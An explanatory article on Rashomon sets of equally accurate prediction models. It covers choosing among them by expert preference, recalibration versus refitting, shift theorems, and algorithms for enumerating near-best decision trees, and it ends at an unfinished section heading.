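# Using expert preferences to choose among equally accurate prediction models

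## Equally accurate models, expert preferences and recalibration

A prediction model estimates the probability of an event from what an organisation knows about a case. Hospitals use such models to estimate the risk that a patient will die or return within a month, and lenders use them to estimate the risk of default. Developers fit a model to some past records and test it on others. Often several quite different models score nearly the same on this test, and someone has to choose which one to deploy.

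The usual choice is the *history-best model*, the one with the lowest loss on historical data, chosen without regard to what experts expect. Loss is any measure of how far predictions fall from outcomes. Suppose a hospital's clinicians object to this model because it lowers the predicted risk for patients with a disease they consider dangerous, while another model with practically the same loss raises it. The hospital could deploy the other model, which is *expert-aligned*, meaning that its behaviour agrees with what domain experts say they expect. Or it could keep the history-best model and adjust or refit it to historical records. Calling a model expert-aligned does not imply that the experts are right, and much of the dispute is about whether they are.

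### Many good models for one dataset

Researchers call the collection of near-best models a *Rashomon set*. Take a class F of candidate models, for instance all decision trees up to a certain size, and write L(f) for the average loss of model f on the records. If f* is the model in F with the lowest loss, the Rashomon set for a tolerance ε is

R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

Semenova and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, give the example of staying within 1% of the best model's accuracy, which sets the tolerance at 0.01. The data don't determine that number, so the organisation has to decide how large a difference in measured accuracy it can ignore. For a model that classifies a million patients, a drop of one percentage point means ten thousand more mistakes.

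Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, measure the tolerance from a reference model instead of the best one. The reference can be a rule already in use, such as an emergency-room flowchart for injury severity. This arguably suits a hospital better, since a hospital mostly wants to know which models are no worse than current practice. Fisher and colleagues also distinguish the set computed on a sample from the set one would find using the whole population. In practice only the sample set is available, so a model can get into it by luck.

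The Rashomon set takes its name from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which four witnesses give incompatible accounts of the same crime. The statistician Leo Breiman (2001) coined the term "Rashomon Effect" in *Statistical Modeling*, and later authors extended the name to the set. His simplest example is a linear regression that may use any five of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 ways to pick the five, and many of the resulting models usually fit within 1% of the best but differ in which variables appear to matter. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times on the same data from different random starting weights, and got 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. He took these results largely as a warning against inferring nature's mechanism from a fitted model. He suggested averaging many competing models as one fix, which tends to improve accuracy but makes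 the result much harder for clinicians to inspect.

Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, treat the effect as an opportunity and illustrate it with data that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, released for a public competition. The data cover about 10,000 applications for home-equity credit lines, with 23 variables each. The models predict whether the borrower fell at least 90 days behind within the first 24 months. They are scored by *AUC*, the probability that a model ranks a random borrower who fell behind as riskier than a random borrower who did not; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Seven types of model scored between 0.757 (a random forest) and 0.806 (a two-layer additive model). For four of them, Rudin and colleagues also measured how much each model relies on three of the variables. They scrambled one variable at a time and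 divided the loss afterwards by the loss before, so 1.18 means an 18% higher loss and 1.00 means no reliance.

| Model | Test AUC | External risk score | Credit inquiries in last 6 months | Share of revolving credit in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.789 | 1.18 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Support vector machine (RBF kernel) | 0.799 | 1.15 | 1.01 | 1.12 |
| Logistic regression | 0.801 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.23 |
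| Two-layer additive model | 0.806 | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.00 |

Logistic regression relies most on the share of revolving credit in use, a variable that the two-layer model does not need at all. A loan officer with views about which variables should count could choose between the models on that basis.

It seems fair to call these four models equivalent, because their AUCs vary by 0.022 to 0.028 across the ten test folds, more than the 0.017 that separates the best of them from the worst. Rudin and colleagues put all seven models in the Rashomon set, which requires a generous tolerance because the random forest's AUC is 0.049 below that of the best model. With a tolerance of 0.01 in AUC, only three of the seven would stay in. When two variables carry overlapping information, a model can rely on either, so a reliance value near 1.00 for one of them does not mean its information is worthless.

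The two-layer model is relevant to expert preferences because Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, built it under *monotonicity constraints*, which require that the prediction never fall (or never rise) as one input increases with the other inputs held fixed. The FICO data came with a list of such constraints, which Chen and colleagues describe as essential to the legal requirements for lending models. The constrained model had the highest AUC of the seven, and there is no sign that the constraints reduced its accuracy. However, Cynthia Rudin co-wrote both papers, so the comparison comes from one of the model's designers.

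Only some datasets allow a choice among equally accurate models. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that this choice arises from noise in the outcomes. Noise makes the loss measured on a sample unreliable, so complicated models overfit and analysts turn to simpler classes of model, where a larger share of the models are close to the best. Loan defaults and hospital deaths are noisy in this sense. When the outcome follows a complicated rule without noise, the set of near-best models can shrink to almost nothing, leaving experts no equally accurate alternative to prefer. For some simple classes, algorithms can now list every model in the set.

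### What a test score leaves open

If future patients resemble past ones, a hospital's choice among the models in the set should make little difference on average. Rudin and colleagues describe this as the standard result of statistical learning theory for models of equal complexity. The choice can still matter to an individual patient, because two models with the same error rate may be wrong about different people. In *Systemizing Multiplicity*, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) reviewed 80 papers on sets of good models and found that about a third deal with such conflicting predictions.

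Average performance becomes relevant under *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it is used on. A new scanner, a change in treatment or a move to another hospital can cause it. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) distinguish two ways a model with a good test score can then fail, and an expert's objection carries different weight in each.

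The records may contain an *artifact*, a pattern that results from how clinicians gave care or how staff collected data and that misleads in the intended use. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied heavily on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. These marks are absent in deployment, when no doctor has yet examined the lesion. In the records, however, the ink is excellent evidence of cancer, possibly better than anything visible in the lesion itself, so a model that ignores it has to score worse there than the best model that uses it.

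*Underspecification* means that one training procedure can yield many models that score alike on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. A sound model would score as well as one that learned the bad pattern, and chance determines which one the procedure returns. D'Amour and colleagues showed this by changing only arbitrary settings, such as the random seed (the number that starts a program's random draws). The resulting models performed similarly on ordinary tests but differently on tests designed to probe them, in applications including medical imaging and health records.

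Choosing within a Rashomon set is a good remedy for underspecification but an unreliable one for artifacts. In an underspecified problem, a sound model, if the class contains one, can be in the set without any loss of measured accuracy. With a strong artifact, the sound model's loss on the records may exceed the best loss by much more than ε, and the gap grows as the artifact becomes more predictive in those records. The sound model is then outside the set, and a hospital that considers only equally accurate models will not find it.

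A hospital cannot tell from the test score which of these situations it is in. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad argue in *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) that all but the simplest tasks are underspecified to some extent, and that fixing this requires information about the task from outside the data. Their example is adding rotated copies of the training images, which may help a model recognise flowers but not traffic signs. Using this method well requires knowing that a sign's orientation carries meaning. Knowledge of this kind can come from clinicians or from other hospitals' records.

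### Ranking and calibration

The AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients by risk, so it does not measure *calibration*, which is whether the predicted probabilities are right. Of the patients a well-calibrated model gives a 10% risk, about 10 in 100 go on to have the event.

*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a test of two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham, on 2 million patients. Their AUCs were nearly equal, at 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but NICE Framingham overestimated risk. If doctors treated everyone above a predicted risk of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham would select 206. Whether two models are equally accurate therefore depends on the measure. A Rashomon set defined by AUC can contain a model that would lead a health service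 to treat nearly twice as many people as another model in the set.

### What recalibration can change

The poor calibration of a model like NICE Framingham is often cheap to repair. *Recalibration* adjusts a model's output probabilities to match observed event rates and leaves the underlying model alone. In the standard version, which Martin, Mamas and colleagues (2017), in *A multiple‐model generalisation of updating clinical prediction models*, set out, an analyst takes the original probability p for each patient and computes a new one, p′, from

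logit(p′) = a + b · logit(p), where logit(p) = ln( p / (1 − p) )

The analyst estimates a and b by fitting this equation to recorded outcomes. The intercept a moves all the predictions up or down. The slope b spreads them out or pulls them closer together, and is below 1 when the original predictions were too extreme. A model that was already well calibrated gets a = 0 and b = 1.

This formula cannot change the order of any two patients when b is positive, as it is for any model that ranks patients better than chance. Suppose the original model gives two patients risks p₁ > p₂. The logit increases with p, so logit(p₁) > logit(p₂). Multiplying both sides by a positive b and adding a to both preserves the inequality, and converting back to probabilities gives p₁′ > p₂′. The AUC depends only on this order, so it does not change. *Individual participant data validation of the PICNICC prediction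 model for febrile neutropenia*, a study of infection risk in children with cancer, reports that changing the slope affected neither the rank order nor the AUC.

Recalibration therefore cannot resolve the clinicians' objection. Suppose a model gives a patient with a certain lung disease a 5% risk of death and an otherwise identical patient without it 8%, and the clinicians are sure that this is backwards (a well-known pneumonia model treated asthma in this way). The hospital finds that the model underestimates risk overall and recalibrates it with a = 0.5 and b = 1, which raises the two risks to 8.0% and 12.5%. The new risks may match the hospital's overall death rate better, but the patient with the lung disease still has the lower predicted risk. No other choice of a and positive b would reverse that order.

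This result assumes a single a and b for everyone. If the hospital estimates a separate intercept for patients with the disease, the order can reverse, but doing so in effect adds a term to the model, which is a step towards refitting it.

### Refitting

*Refitting* re-estimates the model itself on historical or newer records, so each variable's effect can change in size or direction. People say "recalibrating to historical data" for both operations, understandably, since refitting is also a way to improve calibration. Van Calster and colleagues describe a coronary artery disease model whose calibration improved after researchers refitted it by re-estimating its coefficients.

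The coefficients of a model that predicts whether a course of IVF will lead to a live birth show the difference. *External validation of models for predicting cumulative live birth* lists the original values next to those from two updates on newer patients: logistic recalibration by the formula above, and a revision that re-estimated the coefficients individually. A positive coefficient raises the predicted chance of a birth.

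| Predictor | Original | Recalibrated | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration of infertility, per year | −0.029 | −0.022 | −0.016 |
| No previous pregnancy | −0.077 | −0.057 | −0.143 |
| Sperm injection (ICSI) instead of standard IVF | 0.216 | 0.161 | −0.006 |
| Male-factor infertility | −0.101 | −0.075 | 0.051 |

Recalibration multiplied every coefficient by the same number, about 0.75, so each kept its sign and its size relative to the others. Revision nearly doubled one coefficient and changed the sign of two. Both new values are close to zero and may be mostly noise, so they are not good evidence that male infertility helps. Still, the table shows that re-estimating the coefficients can reverse the direction in which a prediction depends on a variable, which recalibration could not do because it only shrank the coefficients.

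Refitting may not reverse the dependence that clinicians dislike. It fits the model to the newer records, and if those contain the same artifact as the old ones, the refitted model will learn it again. Refitting also needs more data than recalibration, because it estimates a coefficient for every predictor, while recalibration estimates only two numbers.

### Choosing and adjusting

Choosing an expert-aligned model from the Rashomon set raises measured loss by at most ε, and it may help the hospital avoid an artifact that its clinicians recognise because they know how the records came about. This bound holds only on the past records. Clinicians can also be wrong or disagree with each other. A dependence that looks absurd may be a real effect that nobody had noticed, and a hospital that rejects every surprising model loses the chance to learn about it.

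The history-best model is supported by recorded outcomes. It can be recalibrated without deciding whose clinical intuition to use, and a modest number of local patients may be enough to estimate a and b. Recalibration fully resolves a complaint that the predicted risks are too high for everyone, but it does not address clinicians' objections to whether a variable raises or lowers the risk.

A hospital can also combine the two approaches by picking the expert-aligned model and then recalibrating it. Recalibration preserves the model's ranking of patients, so it can neither remove an objectionable dependence nor introduce one. If predicted risk never falls as a patient's age rises, it will still never fall after recalibration. A refit gives no such guarantee unless the developers impose the constraint again. The hospital still has to decide which model's ranking of patients to trust, and whether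 any later refit must meet the clinicians' expectations.

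## Theory: when expert knowledge adds to past data

A hospital that has narrowed its options to a Rashomon set has already used most of the information its records contain about the models' accuracy. Suppose it tests two models on 10,000 past patients, and they disagree about 500 of them. Exactly one model is right about each of the 500, since the patient either died or survived. If the models are equally good, each should be right in about 250 of these cases, but by chance their totals will differ by up to 44 in about 95% of such tests. A gap in error rates below 0.4 percentage points is therefore weak evidence that either model is better. The hospital would need about 190,000 patients to detect a gap of 0.1 percentage points at the same rate of disagreement.

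*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) applies similar reasoning to medical models, and treats the Rashomon set as the models that a statistical test cannot tell apart. Only two of the models it compares, both networks of the same type used on abdominal CT scans, differed significantly. The paper concludes that validation and test scores cannot identify a single best model, but this depends on the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.01, the hospital above could show that a model at the edge of its set is worse than the best one. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests that the tolerance might be much smaller than the gap between training and test error. In a set that narrow, the order of the measured losses is probably mostly due to chance.

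### Ties that more records cannot break

More records reduce sampling error, but they cannot always break a tie between models. Suppose every past patient with a certain lung disease went straight to intensive care, and no other patient did. Two models are identical except that one lowers the predicted risk for patients with the disease, and the other lowers it by the same amount for patients sent to intensive care. The two models therefore predict the same risk for each past patient, and their losses are equal however many of these records the hospital collects. If the hospital later treats patients with the disease on an ordinary ward, the first model still lowers their predicted risk, but the second does not. A clinician who knows that intensive care was keeping these patients alive can choose the second model without further data.

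*Revisiting Rashomon* (2021) compares the Rashomon set to a problem in causal inference, where many causal models fit the same probability distribution of observed variables. The analogy is inexact, as the paper notes, because models in a Rashomon set only need to predict about equally well. But it explains why collecting more data of the same kind may not help choose among the models.

*Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) reports an experiment with five decision policies that behaved identically on a simulated task with five jobs to complete. Their success rates differed when the task had six to ten jobs. The researchers then allowed any action that at least one of the policies would take, and found that there was still a way to choose among these actions that succeeded every time. To find it, they had to analyse a model of the changed task, which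 performance on the original task could not have supplied.

Expert knowledge can supply that kind of information, and Rudin and colleagues argue that it can make up for missing or faulty data. This shows only that experts *can* add something. In the example above, a clinician who believed that the lung disease itself protected patients would pick the wrong model and could not discover the mistake from the records.

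### How noise produces the choice

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* explains in four steps how noisy outcomes can give a hospital several good models to choose from, starting with the effect of noise on the loss.

Take the simplest loss, the share of cases a model gets wrong, and suppose that chance flips each recorded outcome with probability ρ, which is below one half. A model with loss L now makes an error in two situations. Either it was wrong before and the outcome did not flip, which has probability L(1 − ρ), or it was right and the outcome flipped, which has probability (1 − L)ρ. Adding the two gives the noisy loss:

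L_ρ = (1 − 2ρ) · L + ρ

Every model's loss moves towards one half, so the gaps between models shrink to 1 − 2ρ times their original size. The variance of the loss on a single case, which is L(1 − L) for this kind of loss, rises for any model that is right more than half the time. The numerical example below uses ρ = 0.2.

| | Without noise | With 20% of outcomes flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate of model A | 5% | 23% |
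| Error rate of model B | 8% | 24.8% |
| Gap between them | 3 points | 1.8 points |
| Variance of model A's loss | 0.048 | 0.177 |

With a tolerance of 0.02, model B is outside the Rashomon set before the noise and inside it afterwards. The noise also makes it harder to measure which model is better. The paper cites estimates that 8% to 38.5% of labels in real datasets are wrong, so this level of noise is not extreme.

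The second step is that higher variance makes measured loss a worse guide to true loss. For models in the set, the paper bounds how far the true loss can exceed the measured one. The main term of the bound is

√( 2σ² · ln(N/α) / n )

where σ² is the largest loss variance in the set, N is the number of models in it, n is the number of records and α is the accepted probability that the bound fails. In the example, the variance is 3.7 times as large with noise, so this term nearly doubles if N stays the same. An analyst sees the effect as overfitting, with a model doing well on its training data and worse on held-out data.

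Analysts usually respond by choosing a simpler class of models, which is the third step. The paper simulated this on four real datasets by adding noise and letting cross-validation choose the depth of a decision tree. The chosen depth fell as noise increased. Boosted trees, which add up many small trees, showed a similar trend towards fewer trees.

In the last step, a larger share of the models in the simpler class are near-best. The researchers call this share the Rashomon ratio. Allowing decision trees one more level adds a huge number of possible trees, most of them bad, so the total grows faster than the number of good ones. The researchers proved this for trees when the leaves of good trees classify clearly more cases correctly than incorrectly and the data include enough uninformative variables. They also calculated the ratio, or a version of it that counts distinct sets of predictions,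 on 19 datasets. It fell as trees went from depth one to depth seven, and as linear models went from one variable to four.

The simpler class has fewer models in total, so even with a larger share of good ones, the hospital could end up with fewer good models than it had before. Rudin uses a geometric argument to show why simple models should still be available. Suppose that every complex model has a simple model within some distance r of it. If the set of good complex models is large enough to hold, say, four separate balls of radius r, then each ball contains at least one simple model, so the set contains at least four. Simple models are useful for expert review because clinicians can read a short decision tree and say which branch they object to.

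Noise also seems to enlarge the set when the analyst keeps the same class of models. The researchers added up to 25% noise to 12 datasets and listed all the near-best decision trees of depth four each time. On average, the number of trees rose with the noise. The trees' predictions also became more varied on most datasets, though not on the FICO credit data, which were probably noisy already. The paper proves an upper limit on this variety. If the best tree's error rate is 5% and the tolerance is 0.01, pairs of prediction sets from the Rashomon set differ on at most 13% of cases on average. An error rate of 30% raises the limit to 45%. The limit does not guarantee that the predictions will differ at all.

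The whole argument is more a plausible mechanism than a proof. The researchers acknowledge that the link from noise to larger Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments, and that they do not know how to extend it to some other kinds of loss. Most of their theorems apply to models scored on how many cases they classify correctly, whereas hospitals often need probabilities. A Rashomon set can also be large without much noise. Rudin and colleagues give the example of a standard collection of handwritten digits, which has little noise but classes so distinct that almost any method works.

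More importantly, the argument is about random noise, not artifacts. It gives more reason to expect that the set contains a model the clinicians can accept, but it isn't evidence that their objection is correct.

### Small changes in the patient population

How much the choice matters depends on how far future patients differ from past ones. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, prove that near-best models stay near-best if the difference is small enough. They measure the difference by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. For past patients with distribution P and future patients with distribution Q, it is

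KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

where the sum runs over all types of case x. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they separate.

The theorem concerns losses between 0 and 1. Suppose a model's expected loss on past patients is within ε/2 of the best possible in its class. If the KL divergence is at most ε²/8, its loss on future patients is within ε of the best model for *those* patients. The proof is short:

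1. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality says that no event's probability can differ between the two populations by more than √(KL/2). With a KL divergence of at most ε²/8, this is at most ε/4.
2. Since losses lie between 0 and 1, the expected loss of any model can change by at most the same amount, ε/4.
3. The model started at most ε/2 behind every other model in the class. Its own loss can rise by ε/4, and the loss of the model that is best for future patients can fall by ε/4. It therefore ends at most ε/2 + ε/4 + ε/4 = ε behind.

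The permitted change is very small. With ε = 0.02, the limit on the KL divergence is 0.0004/8 = 0.00005. A hospital roughly reaches this limit if its share of patients over 75 rises from 20% to 20.4% and nothing else changes. A rise to 21% gives a divergence of about 0.0003, six times the limit. Because the limit grows with the square of the tolerance, ε = 0.05 would just allow the rise to 21%. But few hospitals would regard models five percentage points apart as equally accurate.

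Hsu and colleagues state the theorem for changes in the mix of patients that leave each type of patient's risk the same. The proof doesn't use this condition, so the result appears to hold for any change this small, including one in treatment. But the changes that clinicians worry about are often much larger. When the past records contain something that never occurs once the model is in use, such as surgeons' ink marks around skin lesions, Q(x) is zero for those cases and the KL divergence is infinite.

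When changes in loss stay within the limit, choosing by expert preference can add very little to average accuracy. With ε = 0.02, each model's loss changes by at most 0.005, so the gap between two models changes by at most 0.01. An expert-aligned model that starts 0.005 behind the model that did best on past data can finish at most 0.005 ahead of it. Any model that starts within ε/2 of the best will finish within ε of the best, although all the models may get worse if the new patients are harder to predict.

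The theorem gives no guarantee when the shift exceeds the limit, and choosing well could matter much only in this case. All of a hospital's candidate models may still do well after a large change in its population, because the bound covers the worst case. Whether expert choice helps under a large shift therefore has to be tested with data.

Average loss can also hide harm to a small group. If a disease affects 1% of patients, a model could misclassify all of them and still have an error rate only 0.01 higher than an otherwise identical model that classifies them all correctly. Clinicians may reasonably care about this difference even when the population is stable.

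### Altered records and replacement models

A companion theorem in the same paper covers changes to the records. If K of n records change, every model in the original Rashomon set belongs to the new one once the tolerance increases by 2K/n, because each model's error rate can change by at most K/n, and so can the lowest error rate.

Hsu and colleagues tested this on four datasets with an algorithm that lists all near-best sparse decision trees. They grouped similar records, deleted some from one group, duplicated the same number from another, and flipped the duplicates' outcomes half the time. The changes affected up to 6% of the records. With the larger tolerance, every original tree necessarily stayed in the set. With the original tolerance of 0.03, some trees dropped out, and larger changes removed more. They report that over 80% of trees remained after a 6% change. In the main text they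 attribute this figure to the larger tolerance, but the appendix suggests that it belongs to the original one.

The result for the larger tolerance is only weakly reassuring. With a 6% change to the records, the tolerance rises from 0.03 to 0.15, and a hospital would not call a model equally accurate if it were 15 percentage points less accurate than the best one. The result for the fixed tolerance is more relevant, and it suggests that moderate changes to the records leave much of the set intact.

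The same researchers also studied what an organisation can do after its model has failed. Instead of retraining, it could switch to another member of the set that makes different mistakes. They list complaints from domain experts among the ways an organisation might discover the failure. For any two models f and g, on any set of cases,

| error rate of f − error rate of g | ≤ share of cases on which f and g disagree

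A replacement can therefore help only if it disagrees with the failed model on enough of the affected cases.

To test this, the researchers altered inputs slightly so that the best decision tree would misclassify them, then ran the other near-best trees on the altered data. They used six datasets, including credit and criminal-justice records, each with about 100,000 to 1.5 million near-best trees. Trees whose original predictions differed more from the best tree's tended to do better on the altered data. The rank correlation was above 0.7 on four datasets and weaker on the other two, perhaps because the trees for those two varied less.

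In a further test, ten image classifiers averaged 97% accuracy on unaltered images. When images were altered to fool one classifier, its accuracy fell to 44% on average, while the other nine scored 62% on the same images. Switching to another classifier therefore recovered 18 points of accuracy, but most of the loss remained.

Switching models can help against these attacks because they target one model's particular weaknesses. A new scanner or treatment policy, however, could damage every model that relies on the same variable. Publishing many alternative models also creates a privacy risk. In the paper's tests, an attacker could reconstruct the training data more accurately from many varied trees than from a few similar ones, which is a serious concern with medical records.

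A hospital can use the inequality before a model fails, because it can count how often two models disagree about current patients without knowing who will die. If the models disagree about 2% of current patients, their error rates across all current patients cannot differ by more than two percentage points. A long debate between clinicians and developers over which model to use may not be worthwhile, unless the 2% are a group that particularly needs protection.

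### A break-even rule

How sure should a hospital be of its experts before it accepts a slightly higher historical loss? The rule below is an illustration worked out here, not a result from the literature. It uses four quantities:

- δ is the expert-aligned model's extra loss on historical data.
- π is the chance that the disputed pattern fails in use.
- q is the chance that the experts are right, meaning that their model does better if the pattern fails.
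- Δ is the difference in loss between the two models if the pattern fails, whichever of them is better.

If the pattern holds, which has probability 1 − π, the expert-aligned model costs δ. If the pattern fails, it gains Δ with probability q and loses Δ with probability 1 − q, for an average gain of Δ(2q − 1). The expert-aligned model therefore has the lower expected loss when

πΔ(2q − 1) > (1 − π)δ

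If δ = 0.005, π = 0.2 and Δ = 0.05, the left side is 0.01 · (2q − 1) and the right side is 0.004, so q must exceed 0.7. The table gives the required q for other values of π and δ, with Δ still at 0.05.

| Chance that the pattern fails (π) | Required q if δ = 0.001 | Required q if δ = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.69 | impossible |
| 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

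When the extra historical loss is 0.001, experts who are right somewhat more than half the time are worth following in most of these cases. At 0.005, whether to follow them depends heavily on π. If the chance of failure is below about 9%, even infallible experts cannot make up for the extra loss. If the models have exactly equal loss on the records, as in the intensive-care example, experts are worth following for any q above one half.

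For two models that disagree about 5% of patients, 0.05 is the largest possible Δ, because it requires one model to be right in every disagreement. If the better model is right in 70% of them, Δ is only 0.02. With δ = 0.005 and π = 0.2, the expert-aligned model would then only break even, even if the experts were certain to be right. The measured δ may be partly luck, as in the test on 10,000 patients, so the true loss from following the experts could be smaller than measured.

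The historical records directly measure only one of the four quantities, δ. Data from other hospitals might help estimate π and Δ, and the experts' track record might help estimate q, but much of this will be guesswork. The experts' objection can also be evidence about π. If clinicians can explain *why* a pattern arose, for example from a treatment that the hospital is about to stop, their explanation is a much stronger reason to expect the pattern to fail than mere surprise would be.

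The rule also assumes that the stakes are the same whichever side is wrong, and that the hospital keeps the model it picks. The second assumption often favours the experts too much. If outcomes arrive within weeks and the hospital monitors them, it can replace a failing history-best model before it does much harm. Choosing the expert-aligned model in advance is more valuable when outcomes take years to appear, or when staff act on the predictions in ways that hide the errors.

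### Predictions that nobody follows

So far the comparison has assumed that people act on whichever model the hospital deploys. If a model helps only when clinicians follow it, its realised benefit is roughly

benefit if always followed × share of recommendations followed

Suppose the history-best model would prevent 10 deaths per 1,000 patients if clinicians always followed it, and the expert-aligned model would prevent 9.5. If clinicians follow the history-best model 40% of the time, it prevents 4 deaths. The expert-aligned model prevents as many if they follow it about 42% of the time (4/9.5), and 4.75 if they follow it 50% of the time. These rates are invented, but they illustrate how a small difference in accuracy can matter less than a modest difference in use.

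The calculation assumes that an *override*, a user's decision to act against a model's recommendation, is unrelated to whether the model is right, but the two may well be related. Suppose 80 of 100 recommendations are right and 20 are wrong, and that following a right one gains one unit of benefit while following a wrong one loses one unit. Following all of them gains 60 units. If clinicians follow 40 at random, they gain 24 units on average. If they override all 20 wrong ones and 40 of the right ones, they still follow 40 but gain 40 units. A model with a low rate of use may therefore produce more benefit than the formula implies, and raising its use could reduce the benefit if clinicians start to follow its wrong recommendations.

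However, clinicians may follow an expert-aligned model more often simply because it recommends what they would have done anyway, in which case the extra use adds no benefit. The case for the expert-aligned model is stronger if clinicians also follow it when it disagrees with their first judgement about a particular patient, perhaps because they have checked how it works and found nothing absurd.

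## Methods for finding good models and applying expert preferences

A hospital that wants to choose among equally accurate models has to find them first, because ordinary training software returns only one. For short decision trees, an algorithm can list the whole Rashomon set. For more flexible models, the hospital has to use an approximation or a sample, which may not contain the model its clinicians would have preferred.

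### Listing every good decision tree

A decision tree sorts patients by yes/no questions until they reach a leaf, which holds the prediction. Checking every possible tree is hopeless. A tree with at most d questions in a row is either a single leaf or a question about one of k inputs with a smaller tree on each side, so the number of trees is

N(d, k) = 1 + k · N(d − 1, k − 1)², with N(0, k) = 1

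For 20 inputs and at most four questions in a row, this comes to about 8.4 × 10¹⁸.

Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, avoid most of this work with an algorithm called TreeFARMS. It scores each tree by

objective = error rate + λ · number of leaves

where λ is a penalty that favours small trees. The set contains every tree whose objective is at most (1 + ε) times the lowest one. The tolerance is therefore a proportion, and it applies to a score that includes the tree's size. Suppose λ = 0.01 and the best tree has five leaves and an error rate of 30%, for an objective of 0.35. With ε = 0.05 the threshold is 0.3675, and a tree with two leaves can get in with an error rate of 34.75%. A hospital should look at the plain error rates before it calls such trees equally accurate.

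The algorithm works in four steps:

1. An existing solver finds the tree with the lowest objective, which fixes the threshold.
2. The solver searches again, growing trees one question at a time. For each partial tree it computes a lower bound, meaning an objective that no completed version could beat. If the bound exceeds the threshold, it discards the partial tree and everything that could grow from it.
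3. For each remaining group of patients, the program lists the subtrees that fit within the allowance left over by the rest of the tree.
4. It joins left and right subtrees whose objectives add up to no more than the allowance, and repeats this until it has whole trees.

Most of the time saved comes from the second step, known as branch and bound. Suppose there are 1,000 patients, the lowest objective is 0.18 and ε = 0.10, so the threshold is 0.198. A partial tree has three leaves, and λ is again 0.01. Two of the leaves are final and misclassify 160 patients between them. Even if further questions could classify everyone in the third leaf correctly, the objective would be at least 0.16 + 0.03 = 0.19. This lower bound is below the threshold, so the partial tree stays in the search. But the third leaf may contain patients with identical records and different outcomes, whom no tree can separate.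 If this makes 12 errors unavoidable, the lower bound rises to 0.202 and the program discards the tree.

TreeFARMS stores subtrees with the same objective as a group. Many subtrees tie because the number of errors is always a whole number, so grouping them saves a lot of memory. The set of trees can still be very large. Xin and colleagues found about 10¹² trees for COMPAS, a collection of American criminal records that researchers use to predict reoffending, with λ = 0.005 and a tolerance of 15%. When the set is this large, the program can draw trees at random from its compressed list.

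They also checked whether simpler methods would have found the same trees. On Monk2, a small benchmark, TreeFARMS found about 10⁸ trees in 46 seconds. A Bayesian method that samples trees found 488 distinct trees in the same time. Most of the trees from this and three other simple methods were not good enough to be in the set. So if a hospital trains a few hundred trees on resampled data and its clinicians like none of them, it has learned very little about whether a good tree they would like exists.

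Error rate can be a poor measure for choosing the set of good models when the outcome is rare. In one example from Xin and colleagues, the tree with the lowest objective was a single leaf that made the same prediction for everyone. A hospital where 95% of patients survive could easily get this result. *Balanced accuracy* avoids this problem by averaging the accuracy for people who had the event and the accuracy for people who did not. Xin and colleagues also prove that an error-rate set with a wide enough threshold contains all the trees that do well on balanced accuracy, so one search can find the good trees under both measures.

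### Faster searches and finer cut points

TreeFARMS users must set the tolerance in advance, and a slightly too generous value can produce billions of trees. Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues (2025), in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees*, instead list the trees from best to worst, so the user can stop at any time. For each question, their program keeps sorted lists of left and right subtrees. The best tree combines the first entry of each list, and the next best replaces one of those entries with the one below it. On 30 datasets, the program was up to 100 times faster than TreeFARMS and typically used about a tenth of the memory.

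Stopping early may be enough for some purposes. On 26 of 29 datasets, the 100 best trees gave nearly the same five most important variables as the 10,000 best. Stopping early is riskier when the hospital wants a rare tree that satisfies an unusual rule, since that tree could be anywhere on the list.

*From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster program, PRAXIS, which may miss some trees because it replaces the lower bound with a quick estimate. For each possible question, PRAXIS uses a fast method to build a reasonable tree on each side, and drops the question if the two trees together exceed the threshold. It can wrongly drop a question when the fast method's trees are much worse than the best possible ones, but in the paper's tests it regularly recovered almost the whole set. The time per tree found is at most proportional to n·k³·d³ for n patients,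 k inputs and depth d, so doubling the number of inputs multiplies it by up to eight. Earlier methods could need exponential time per tree in the worst case.

All three programs need yes/no inputs, so someone has to turn age into questions such as "over 65?" before the search starts. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026) show in *ArborEnum* that a coarse choice of cut points can hide many good trees and even important variables. Their algorithm allows every cut point but skips most of them without checking. Suppose the threshold allows 75 errors, counting the leaf penalty as errors, and a cut at one age leads to 85. A nearby cut that moves only 8 patients to the other side can remove at most 8 errors, which leaves at least 77, so the program skips it. A cut that moves 12 patients might reduce the errors to 73, so the program has to check it. The approximate versions of ArborEnum had a median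 speed-up of 270 times.

Finer cut points can matter to clinicians, who may reject a tree only because it splits blood pressure at a value they consider meaningless. The complete list is still practical only for shallow trees, because finding even one optimal tree becomes intractable as depth grows.

### Additive models and neural networks

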